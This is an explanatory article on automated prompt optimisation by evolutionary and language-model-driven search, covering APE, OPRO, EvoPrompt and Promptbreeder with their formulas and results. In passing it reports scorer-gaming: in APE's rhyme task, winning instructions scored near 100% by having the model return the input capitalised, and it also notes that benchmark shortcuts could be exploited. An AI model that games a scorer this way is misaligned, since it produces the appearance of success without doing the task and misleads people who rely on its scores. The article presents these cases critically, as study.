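# Automated prompt optimisation by evolutionary search, and its use in steering AI agents

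## What is automated prompt optimisation?

Automated prompt optimisation uses a computer program to write, test and revise a large language model's prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The program proposes a prompt, runs the model with it on a batch of tasks, scores the answers and uses the scores to choose which prompts to keep and vary. In most methods, the program uses a language model to propose prompts. The process changes only the prompt, not the tested model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

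The choice of prompt can affect a model's performance considerably. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, tested the open model Gemma-4-31B on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The model scored 54.3% with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." It averaged 74.3% with three prompts that an optimiser had rewritten for the task, each from a separate run. The rewritten prompts also explained how to reason about the task and what form the answer should take. Some of the twenty-point gain may therefore come from giving answers in the form that the scorer accepts, rather than from better reasoning.

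Changing only the wording of an instruction can change a model's accuracy. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested short instructions with Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." It was only 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the meaning of the other two.

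Newer systems seem less sensitive to rewording on average, though the evidence is narrow. *KairosAgent* (2026) reports that rephrasing one part of a forecasting agent's instructions, while keeping the meaning, changed accuracy by at most 1.95 percentage points, in no consistent direction. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) also found that paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy in four systems that answer questions about pathology images. But between 8% and 23% of individual answers changed, with the new errors and new successes roughly cancelling out.

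### Why wording matters to a language model

A language model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The prompt is part of that text, so the model uses it to compute every token of the answer. The model may therefore respond differently to two phrasings that a person would understand as the same request.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put this in mathematical form. Write h₀ and h₁ for the model's internal states after two prompts with the same meaning, and π(y | h) for the probability it gives to the next token y. To a first approximation,

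|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The left side is the change in output caused by the rewording. The right side is an upper bound on that change, equal to how steeply the output responds to the internal state times the distance between the two states. Image classifiers tend to bring pictures of the same class closer together from layer to layer, which keeps that distance small. Liu and Chu found the opposite in language models. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

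A high upper bound allows a large difference but doesn't guarantee one, and the approximation gets worse as the two states move apart. Liu and Chu found better evidence in a further experiment, where forcing the two states to coincide at a chosen layer reduced the sensitivity. All their models were small, with at most four billion parameters, and several were years old, so the result explains how sensitivity can arise but not how much of it remains in the largest models.

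### The problem stated formally

In the simplest case there is one instruction and a set of questions with known answers. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, write ρ for the instruction, Q for a question, A for its correct answer and f for the score, and look for

ρ* = arg max over ρ of E[ f(ρ, Q, A) ]

that is, the instruction with the highest expected score over the questions that might come up. If f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is simply the accuracy.

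Many systems use more than one prompt. A system prompt comes before every exchange and sets the model's role and rules. A task-prompt is the instruction given with each question, and is usually what the search tries to improve. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps towards a goal, often with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Its scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that let it do this. A rollout is one complete run of a model or agent on one task, together with its score.

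Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, cover all of these with one formula. Let Φ be the whole system, Π the collection of its prompts, Θ the weights of its models and T the distribution of tasks. Each task has an input x and some material m for marking the output, such as a correct answer or a set of software tests, and the measure μ turns output and marking material into a score between 0 and 1. The problem is then

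Π* = arg max over Π of E[ μ( Φ(x; Π, Θ), m ) ], with (x, m) drawn from T and at most B rollouts

Agrawal and colleagues define the problem so that both the prompts Π and the weights Θ can vary, because they want to compare prompt optimisation with training. In prompt optimisation itself, Θ is fixed and only Π changes.

The limit B matters because nobody can compute the expectation exactly. An optimiser has to estimate it by running a prompt on a sample of n tasks and averaging the scores. The standard error of that average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, Liu and colleagues measured σ at about 0.48, so a trial on ten questions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, so an optimiser with a fixed budget can try fewer prompts if it measures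 each one more accurately. With 250 rollouts and two new prompts per round, Liu and colleagues' optimiser can run eleven rounds if it tries each prompt on ten questions, but only four if it uses twenty-five.

### Why ordinary gradient methods do not apply

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. They calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it. This method requires quantities that can change by tiny amounts. Words can't change this way, since there is no sentence one hundredth of the way from "Solve the problem" to "Break this down".

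Researchers have partly worked around this. One approach, soft prompting, replaces the words with lists of numbers and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent. Another keeps the words and uses gradients to suggest which of them to swap. Both need access to the model's internals. As Zhou and colleagues point out, gradients take more computation as models grow, and companies increasingly offer their models through an interface (an API) that may not provide them. Gradients are even harder to use with agents, because the steps between prompt and score include web searches, program runs and others that have no useful derivative.

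The remaining option is black-box optimisation, in which the searcher tries prompts and has only their scores to work from.

### Evolution with a language model as the source of variants

Evolutionary algorithms are an old family of black-box methods. They keep a population of candidates, here prompts, and repeat a cycle of variation, inheritance and selection. Variation makes new candidates by altering an existing one (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover). Inheritance means that a new candidate keeps most of its parent's text, so a useful line found in the third round can still be there in the tenth. Selection gives each candidate a score, called its fitness, and keeps the better ones as parents for the next round.

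Variation was the obstacle to evolving text, because classical mutation is random. In genetic programming, the branch of the field that evolves computer programs, mutation replaces a randomly chosen part of a program with a randomly generated one. The same change to an English sentence nearly always produces nonsense, so there is nothing useful to select.

The solution was to have a language model produce the variants. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) traces this approach to *Evolution through Large Models* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2022), which used a model trained on records of code edits. Because of this training, the model's mutations resemble changes a programmer might make, and many of the mutated programs still run. Lehman and colleagues used it to evolve Python programs that build walking robots in a simulated world, and obtained hundreds of thousands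 of working programs. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) used an ordinary language model for crossover, with no special training. The method places several parents one after another in a prompt, has the model continue the text, and takes the continuation as the offspring. It worked on code, and Meyerson and colleagues also applied it to English sentences and to prompts for image generators. Extending it to prompts for language models is a small step.

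However, a language model's mutations are biased towards certain outputs. Gurkan and colleagues ran chains of 300 mutations in which each new program replaced its parent whatever its quality. This neutral control shows what mutation does without selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a program structure that had already appeared. The model kept changing details, such as "left" to "right", inside the same few templates, and often went back and forth between two of them. Classical random mutation showed no comparable convergence. The experiment used small programs that steer an agent around a grid, not prompts, and the rate of convergence varied with the instruction and the model. But if prompts behave similarly, a population of them will drift towards whatever the mutating model tends to write, so we cannot assume that a trait spread because selection favoured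 it.

### Why a search needs two sets of tasks for scoring

A search that keeps the highest-scoring of many prompts selects partly for luck. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of five points, and the best of the twenty will score about 59% on average. The extra nine points are selection noise and disappear when the prompt is tested on new questions.

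For this reason, researchers divide their tasks into three sets. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) uses a typical split for most of its benchmarks, with 150 training examples, 300 validation examples and 300 test examples. The optimiser uses the training examples to learn what the task is like and where a prompt fails, and the validation examples to compare prompts and pick a winner. Researchers use the test examples only to measure the final result. The validation set would give a biased measure, because the search chose the winner for doing well on it. Using the test set to choose the winner would introduce the same bias there.

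Yang and colleagues did not use a validation set by default. They argued that if all candidate prompts overfit to a similar extent, their ranking stays the same, so overfitting does little harm to the choice of prompt. In the two settings they checked, validation scores did rise and fall with training scores. Training scores can still overstate the size of the gain, however, and their training accuracies were often 5% to 20% above their test accuracies.

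The ranking can also be wrong. In one experiment in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a search on HotpotQA with a DeepSeek model found a prompt that scored 1.3 points above the starting prompt on the validation set but 0.8 points below it on 500 held-out test questions. Both differences were well within the selection noise of about 3.8 points, so the search probably achieved nothing. Another search in the same study accepted one edit out of twenty because of a 0.8-point gain. That edit, a rule that made the answers wordier, lowered the test score by 6.2 points, a loss that only the held-out questions revealed.

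### The line of descent

The following sections examine methods that appeared within about four years. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which has a language model repeatedly guess an instruction from example questions and answers, and keeps the guess that scores best. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), from Yang and colleagues in 2023, shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. EvoPrompt, from the same year, has the model carry out the crossover and mutation steps of two standard evolutionary algorithms. Promptbreeder, also from 2023, evolves both the task-prompts and the mutation-prompts, which tell the model how to alter the task-prompts.

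DSPy, a framework that Omar Khattab and colleagues released in 2023, takes a software engineering approach to the problem. A developer builds a system out of modules, declares each module's inputs and outputs, and leaves the exact prompts to an optimiser. DSPy's best-known optimiser is MIPRO, whose 2024 version, MIPROv2, searches over instructions and worked examples together. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses that model to pick the next combination to try. MIPROv2 became the usual baseline, and Agrawal and colleagues set out to beat it in 2025 with GEPA (Genetic-Pareto). In GEPA, a language model reads the record of a run, identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt accordingly.

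By 2026 the search had moved beyond single prompts to other parts of the agent. SkillOpt revises skill files, the written guidance that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* examines it alongside GEPA. In *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also evolve the agent's workflow. Their agent always analyses a problem, then models it mathematically, then writes code, but the search varies the reasoning steps and tool calls within those phases. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use the term "self-evolving agents" for systems that adapt their behaviour over time through tools, memory and feedback, and distinguish them from models that improve their own internal capabilities.

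## How do APE and OPRO get a language model to write its own instructions?

APE and OPRO both have a language model write many instructions and keep the ones that score best. The main difference is that OPRO also shows the model earlier instructions and their scores.

### How APE guesses an instruction from examples

APE starts from a task with known inputs and outputs but no instruction. The inputs might be "won" and "unwrapped", and the outputs "lost" and "wrapped". Zhou and colleagues put five randomly chosen pairs into a short story for a language model to finish. The story opens with "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs", lists what the friend wrote for each input, and stops after the words "The instruction was". A language model continues a text in a likely way, and a likely continuation here is an instruction that would have produced those outputs.

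This template has the instruction at the end because most language models write from left to right. Zhou and colleagues moved the instruction to the front for models that can also fill a gap in the middle of a text. One template for these models begins "I instructed my friend to" and leaves a gap. Another describes a Professor Smith who has received some instructions, and gives the pairs as the professor's responses. When Zhou and colleagues swapped one gap-filling template for another, accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others.

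The model picks its words partly at random, so running the same template again gives a different guess. Zhou and colleagues normally collected 50 guesses. When they varied the number from 4 to 128 on six tasks, the best instruction kept improving, though by less and less, and it matched human-written instructions at 64 guesses.

APE then scores each candidate in one of two ways. Execution accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly when it has the instruction. The alternative is the log probability of the correct answer,

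log P(A | [ρ; Q])

where [ρ; Q] is the instruction ρ followed by the question Q. This measure gives credit for partial progress. An instruction that raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 20% gets a better score, even if the model still answers wrongly. Zhou and colleagues expected this to help in telling weak candidates apart, but across 24 tasks execution accuracy agreed better with accuracy on test questions, so they made it the default. The score can also measure something other than accuracy, and in one experiment they searched for instructions that made answers more truthful or more informative.

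### Dropping weak candidates early

To avoid using most of its computation on bad instructions, APE first tests every candidate on a small random sample of questions. It drops the low scorers, tests the rest on new questions and updates each one's average score. It repeats this until only a few candidates are left, then tests those on the whole training set.

Here is an example with invented numbers. There are 50 candidates and 400 training questions.

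| Stage | Candidates | New questions for each | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 3 | 3 | 340 | 1,020 |
| Total | | | 2,420 |

Scoring all 50 candidates in full would take 20,000 runs, while early filtering takes about 12% of that computation. But a good instruction can score poorly on a small sample by chance. If a candidate needs at least 14 correct answers out of 20 to pass the first stage, an instruction with a true accuracy of 80% will fail about 9% of the time. That hardly matters if the pool contains several good instructions, but it matters more if there is only one.

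### What APE achieved in 2022

Zhou and colleagues ran their main tests on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They used 24 "instruction induction" tasks, most of them simple, such as making a word plural, adding two numbers or translating a word into French. On all 24, APE's instructions did as well as or better than instructions that people had written and checked. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human instructions.

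The paper's title calls language models "human-level prompt engineers", which refers to how well they write instructions, not how well they do the tasks. Even with APE's best instruction for the synonyms task, the model was right only 22% of the time.

One of the 24 results is also not a real success, because the winning instruction scored well through a flaw in the scorer. The task was to give a word that rhymes with the input, and the instruction told the model to return the input with a capital first letter. Every word rhymes with itself, so the scorer marked nearly all of these answers correct. Four of the five instructions that survived filtering used some version of this trick and scored 99% or 100%, while the one that asked for a rhyme scored 55%.

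Zhou and colleagues also chose 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and reported that APE did at least as well as the human prompt on 17 of them. It scored higher on 13, the same on four and lower on four. On the scale they used, random guessing scores 0 and a human expert scores 100. The largest gain was on counting objects, from 2 to 44, and the largest loss was on choosing a humorous misspelling of a film or band name, from 1.3 to −14.7. Both prompts scored below 20 on many of the tasks, so APE often did poorly even when it beat the human prompt.

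The best-known product of APE is a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Researchers already knew that starting text-davinci-002's answers with "Let's think step by step." raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Zhou and colleagues used this phrase to generate worked solutions and discarded those with wrong answers. They then had APE search for an opening, beginning with "Let's", that made the remaining solutions as probable as possible. It found one that starts "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the purpose is to make sure the answer is right.

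The new opening raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%, and on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, from 78.7% to 82.0%. These gains are small, and some of the GSM8K gain may be luck, because a score near 40% on its 1,319 test questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The new opening was better on only six of the 12 reasoning tasks that Zhou and colleagues tried.

APE is also limited because it searches for one instruction to cover a whole task. Wang, An and colleagues (2024) argued in *One Prompt is not Enough* that a single instruction without worked examples may not be enough for a complex task. Their method sorts the examples into groups by meaning, uses APE to propose an instruction for each group, and sends each new question to the nearest group. In tests on 50 tasks, it beat six earlier methods in 81% of comparisons on average.

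### Why more rounds of APE added little

APE has an optional step in which the model writes new versions of the best candidates, which are then scored in turn. When Zhou and colleagues tested this on putting sentences into the passive, the overall quality of the pool rose each round and levelled off after about three, but the best instruction usually stayed the same. They also compared APE with and without this step on six tasks. The extra rounds helped slightly where APE had done worse than the human instructions and made little difference elsewhere. They left the step out of their default method.

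They explained that resampling helps most when the first batch contains no good instruction. These tasks were simple enough that 50 guesses usually included one, which left little for resampling to improve.

The resampling prompt probably contributed too, because it asks for "a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning". A paraphrase can gain a few points from better wording, but it can't add a new idea, such as telling the model to check its answer. Gurkan and colleagues' experiments with programs also suggest that when a language model rewrites something repeatedly, it tends to return to the same few forms. In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) likewise blamed a loss of diversity, and designed their method to prevent it.

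*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of search, in which language-model agents tuned the settings of machine-learning systems. The first round brought most of the improvement on every task. Changing the rule for accepting a proposal had almost no effect on the result, so the quality of the model's proposals mattered far more than how the search chose among them. If this also holds for prompts, extra rounds will help only when they give the model a reason to propose something different.

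### How OPRO uses the scores of earlier prompts

OPRO shows a language model how well earlier prompts scored so that it can write better ones. Yang and colleagues used one model, the optimiser, to write prompts and another, the scorer, to answer questions with them. At each step the optimiser receives a text called the meta-prompt, which contains the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, listed from worst to best, and three example questions with answers. It ends with a request for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

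The program runs the meta-prompt eight times to get eight new prompts. The scorer tries each one on the same 3.5% of the GSM8K training questions, about 260. The program then adds the new prompts and scores to the list, keeps the best 20 and starts the next step. A full run of 200 steps can produce 1,600 prompts and need about 420,000 answers from the scorer.

OPRO's optimiser can compare the whole list of prompts and look for what the better ones have in common. It isn't told to keep an old prompt's meaning, as it would be with APE's resampling prompt. One run started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. It found "Let's break it down!" at step 4, with 71.3%, and "Let's do the math!" at step 6, with 78.2%. The best prompt came at step 107, with 80.2%. So OPRO also had diminishing returns, with about 90% of the total gain coming in the first six steps.

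Yang and colleagues checked whether the history of scores was responsible for the improvement. They had the optimiser write 50 prompts in a single step, giving it example questions and the starting prompt with its score, but no further attempts. None of the 50 beat the starting prompt, which scored 60.8% on the test questions. The step-by-step search had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%, after producing about as many prompts. On a second task, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, the step-by-step search also did better, though by less, scoring 84.5% against 80.0%.

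Removing either the scores or the example questions from the meta-prompt made OPRO perform worse. Listing the prompts from worst to best worked better than the reverse, perhaps because a language model's output tends to resemble the text at the end of its input.

### OPRO's results in 2023

OPRO's best prompt for GSM8K was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With PaLM 2-L as the scorer, it reached 80.2% on the test questions, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." and 34.0% for no prompt. This version of PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, and Yang and colleagues placed the prompt at the start of its answer, so the model was continuing the prompt as text rather than following it as an instruction.

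Yang and colleagues reported the prompt with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so they used the test set to choose the winner, and the 80.2% includes some selection noise. That noise can hardly explain a gain of more than eight points on 1,319 questions, but it could easily explain the 0.3-point gap between this prompt and the next best, "Break this down."

The gains were smaller with text-bison, a Google model trained to follow instructions. The best OPRO prompt scored 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step." On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks, OPRO's prompts beat that phrase by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison.

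It is hard to tell how much OPRO improved on APE, because the reported scores for APE on GSM8K differ widely. Yang and colleagues measured APE's step-by-step prompt at 58.8% with PaLM 2-L, which puts OPRO 21 points ahead. Fernando and colleagues list APE at 77.9% with a model of the same name, which would reduce OPRO's lead to about two points. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or put the prompt in different places.

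### Does the optimising model have to be a strong one?

APE can work with a fairly weak writing model. Zhou and colleagues compared eight OpenAI models and found that larger models wrote better instructions on average, but small models also produced some good instructions if they made enough attempts. The larger models were cheaper to use despite their higher price per token, because they wrote shorter instructions and most of the cost came from processing each instruction again with every test question.

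OPRO is harder for the writing model, which has to learn from a list of scores. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) repeated the GSM8K experiment with one model as both optimiser and scorer.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7b | 24.3% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaMa-2-13b | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| LLaMa-2-70b | 39.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% |

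One study of OPRO concluded that small models can't optimise their own prompts. Its results support this only in part, since OPRO helped the smallest LLaMa model and hurt the largest one most. For both models, the best prompt OPRO found was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with arithmetic. The same model was both optimiser and scorer in each run, so the experiment also can't fully separate poor optimising from poor scoring.

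The wording of the meta-prompt also affected accuracy. With LLaMa-2-13b, four versions of the meta-prompt gave final accuracies between 10.4% and 31.2%, so a person still had to write one good prompt by hand. OPRO did work with Gemini-Pro, but it took 21 hours, compared with four hours for using the step-by-step phrase.

Yang and colleagues' own results show that the strongest model isn't always the best optimiser. They give these GSM8K test scores for the best prompt from each one:

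| Optimiser | PaLM 2-L as scorer | text-bison as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, instruction-tuned | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, not instruction-tuned | 79.9% | – |
| text-bison | – | 68.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 62.7% |

GPT-4 came last with both scorers. Yet it did much better than the other models when Yang and colleagues used OPRO to find the shortest route through 50 points. Its routes were 11% longer than the optimum, while those of GPT-3.5 Turbo were 133% longer and those of text-bison 220% longer. Skill at numerical search evidently doesn't guarantee good prompts. For both scorers, the best prompt came from a model in the scorer's own family, so the ability to write prompts that suit the scorer may matter more than general ability. This is only a guess, because so few pairs of models were tested.

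Later work broadly supports the need for a capable optimising model. Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, tested OPRO and two other methods on three fairly small models and four specialised tasks. They report that these methods sometimes made the prompts considerably worse, though they ran the comparison to show the value of their own method, which did better. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) describes a newer method that diagnoses failures before it edits the prompt. It did better with stronger optimising models and had its best overall results with GPT-5, but a rival method, ACE, outperformed it with smaller ones. The optimising model therefore needs to be stronger when the method leaves more for it to work out.

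### What later models have done to these benchmarks

The scores from 2022 and 2023 are now out of date. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes GSM8K as a saturated benchmark that researchers have gradually stopped using, and estimates that about 5% of its questions contain errors. A model that already answers nearly all the error-free questions correctly can't improve by as much as the eight points OPRO gained.

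Some of this progress came from training on the benchmark itself. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data, though it checked that the test questions were not there. Smaller models may also have been trained on GSM8K. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a test for memorised text to four small open models and flagged 21% to 78% of the GSM8K questions, depending on the model, but none in a version of the benchmark with redefined arithmetic operators. A prompt search on GSM8K may therefore partly reward wording that helps a model reproduce memorised solutions.

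*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models had passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and it replaces all 23 tasks with harder ones. It also reports that some of the old tasks had shortcuts. In one, the model has to name a shape from its drawing commands, and the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands. A prompt that stated this rule would score well in APE or OPRO without the model reasoning about shapes, as the capital-letter trick did for rhymes.

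## How do EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder evolve prompts?

EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder both evolve a population of prompts. EvoPrompt uses the same instructions for making new prompts throughout the search, while Promptbreeder evolves those instructions too.

### EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, adapted two standard evolutionary algorithms to text. The simpler one is a genetic algorithm, which combines two parents and then makes a random change. Here is an invented example, in which the task is to classify film reviews and the program has picked two parents:

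- "Read the review and label it positive or negative."
- "Read the review and judge the writer's attitude."

The program gives both prompts to a language model and asks it to perform crossover, then mutation. Crossover might produce "Read the review, judge the writer's attitude and label it positive or negative." Mutation might then change this to "Study the review, work out how the writer feels and label it positive or negative." The request also includes a worked example of the two steps, which helps the model carry them out correctly.

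The program picks parents by roulette-wheel selection. If prompt i has score sᵢ and there are N prompts, the chance of picking it is

pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

A prompt that scores 75% is therefore only one and a half times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 50%. Selection is stronger at the end of each round, when the program keeps the best N of the N old and N new prompts. The choice of parents seems to matter little. When Guo and colleagues picked parents at random, accuracy on a five-label sentiment task fell only from 49.9% to 48.7%.

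### Differential evolution with words

EvoPrompt's other scheme imitates differential evolution, an algorithm designed for lists of numbers. To improve a candidate x, it takes three other candidates a, b and c and computes

y = a + F(b − c)

where F is a fixed number that sets the size of the step. It then builds a new candidate by taking some entries from x and the rest from y, and replaces x if the new candidate scores better. In a common variant, a is the best candidate so far.

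Subtraction isn't defined for sentences, so Guo and colleagues replaced each operation with an instruction to the language model. Suppose b and c are the two parents from the previous example. The best prompt so far, a, is "Decide whether this film review is positive or negative." The prompt to improve, x, is "Answer with one word, positive or negative."

| Step | With numbers | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
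| Find where b and c differ | b − c | "label it positive or negative"; "judge the writer's attitude" |
| Mutate only those parts | F(b − c) | "mark it as favourable or unfavourable"; "work out how the writer feels" |
| Put some of the result into a | a + F(b − c) | "Work out how the writer feels, then decide whether this film review is positive or negative." |
| Cross this with x | mix x and y | "Work out how the writer feels, then answer with one word, positive or negative." |

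The program scores the last prompt and keeps it if it beats x. Every prompt in the population takes a turn as x.

The analogy is loose, since F has no real counterpart in text. Guo and colleagues had a separate reason for changing only the parts where b and c differ. Both prompts have survived selection, so the wording they share probably helps and should stay. Their tests support this on one task, judging whether a sentence is subjective or objective. Accuracy was 75.6% with the full scheme, 69.9% when the model could mutate all of both prompts, and 69.8% when a random prompt replaced the best one. On a text-simplification task, the same changes lowered the score by less than half a point.

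### What EvoPrompt achieved

Guo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the prompts and tested them on GPT-3.5 and on Alpaca-7b, a small open model. They usually ran ten rounds and kept ten prompts in each. They calculate the number of model calls as N × T × (1 + |D|), where N is the number of prompts kept, T is the number of rounds and |D| is the number of validation questions. With 200 validation questions, a run takes 10 × 10 × 201 = 20,100 calls.

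On seven classification tasks with Alpaca-7b, the scores average 69.7% for hand-written instructions, 73.7% for APE, 76.2% for the genetic algorithm and 77.1% for differential evolution. (The published averages for hand-written instructions and APE are 71.1% and 73.8%, but these don't match the scores in the table.) Half of differential evolution's gain over hand-written instructions comes from the subjectivity task, where the hand-written instruction scored 49.8%, about the same as guessing. On the three tasks that involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, the hand-written instruction already scored about 90%, and the gain was at most 1.5 points.

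Differential evolution was most useful when the starting prompts were poor. Starting from the ten worst prompts for the five-label sentiment task, it reached 48.6%, compared with 47.8% for the genetic algorithm. From the ten best prompts, both reached 49.6%. The 0.8-point gap is small, given that results varied by up to two points between repeated runs.

On 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard with GPT-3.5, differential evolution beat the prompt "Let's think step by step." by 3.5 points on average, and the genetic algorithm beat it by 2.5. The largest single gain was 25 points. Guo and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its cost. They also took the 50 validation questions for each task from the test set, so the final scores may be partly based on questions the search had already used.

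### What Promptbreeder evolves

Fernando and colleagues released Promptbreeder in 2023 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. EvoPrompt starts with a population of prompts people have written for the task, but Promptbreeder needs only a short description of the problem. For GSM8K, the description was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral."

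Each member of Promptbreeder's population is a "unit of evolution", which normally contains two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model receives the question with one task-prompt and writes out its reasoning. It then receives that reasoning with the other task-prompt and gives a final answer. In some experiments, a unit also contains two or three worked solutions that led to correct answers, which appear before the question in the model's input.

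Promptbreeder creates its first population from hand-written lists of 56 mutation-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt.", and 39 thinking-styles. The thinking-styles are general advice or questions about problem-solving, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" To make a task-prompt, the program picks one entry at random from each list, adds the problem description and has the language model continue the text. Each unit in the population holds two task-prompts made this way and a mutation-prompt. For GSM8K, this produced sensible prompts such as "Draw a diagram representing the problem." and odd ones such as "Do NOT use words to write your answer."

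Selection works by tournament. The program picks two units at random and scores each on 100 random training questions. It then replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Each generation pairs up all 50 units for 25 tournaments.

### Following one prompt through both levels

The basic mutation joins a mutation-prompt M to a task-prompt P and has the language model continue:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

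where + means placing one text after the other. Suppose P is the GSM8K problem description, and M is a shortened version of a mutation-prompt from the starting list, "explain the instruction, as if you were explaining it to a child". The model might return this invented P′: "Read the story, find the numbers and work out what the question asks. Write the answer as a number."

Promptbreeder also mutates M, using a hyper-mutation-prompt H:

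M′ = LLM(H + M)

H is always "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". A possible M′ here is "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child". This appeared in a run on GSM8K, although Fernando and colleagues don't say which mutation-prompt it came from. The program immediately applies M′ to the unit's task-prompt. With the P′ above, this might give "Find the numbers. Work out the answer. Write it as a number."

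The new unit keeps M′ and competes in later tournaments. The tournaments score a unit only on how well its task-prompts work for arithmetic questions, so M′ has no score of its own. If M′ produces good task-prompts, its unit will tend to win, and the program will copy M′ along with them. But a poor mutation-prompt can also spread if it is in the same unit as a good task-prompt.

### The mutation operators

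Fernando and colleagues sort their operators, the different ways of producing a new unit, into five classes.

**Direct mutation** has two operators. First-order prompt generation applies a mutation-prompt M to a task-prompt P, giving P′ = LLM(M + P). Zero-order prompt generation doesn't use the existing task-prompts. It gives the model the problem description followed by "A list of 100 hints:" and takes the first hint as the new task-prompt. This returns the search to the original problem if the population has drifted from it.

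**Estimation of distribution mutation** has three operators, all of which show the model a list of prompts to continue:

- The basic operator lists the current task-prompts in random order, leaving out any that are nearly identical to another. It doesn't show their scores, because in early trials the model made no sense of them and copied entries from the list. OPRO, by contrast, depends on showing scores.
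- The rank and index operator lists the task-prompts from worst to best, but describes the order as best to worst. Without the false description, the model's new prompts were too similar to the last entry.
- Lineage-based mutation lists the unit's ancestors that were once the best in the population, from oldest to newest, so that the model can continue the trend.

**Hypermutation** has two operators that change the mutation-prompt. First-order hypermutation is the step M′ = LLM(H + M). In zero-order hypermutation, the model writes a new mutation-prompt from the problem description and a random thinking-style, without using the old mutation-prompt. In both cases, the program then applies the new mutation-prompt to the unit's task-prompt.

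**Lamarckian mutation**, which has one operator, is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. The program gives the model a solution that reached the correct answer and prompts it to infer what instruction the solution's writer had received, much as APE does with inputs and outputs. The inferred instruction becomes the new task-prompt.

**Crossover and context shuffling** are the last two operators. After any other mutation, the program has a 10% chance of replacing a task-prompt with one from another unit, favouring units with high scores. This crossover moves a whole prompt, whereas EvoPrompt's blends two. Context shuffling changes the list of stored worked solutions. When the list is full, a new correct solution replaces a random old one, and sometimes the program redraws the whole list.

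This makes ten operators, although Fernando and colleagues say there are nine and that the program applies one at random each time it copies a unit. Only eight of the ten can be applied this way, since crossover follows another operator and context shuffling mostly happens after scoring. The appendix's table of success rates has seven rows, which also gives eight operators if the single row for direct mutation covers both kinds. Fernando and colleagues don't explain their count, but treating crossover and context shuffling as one operator would give nine. *ReflectivePrompt* (2025), which introduces a later evolutionary method, lists the two together in its summary of Promptbreeder.

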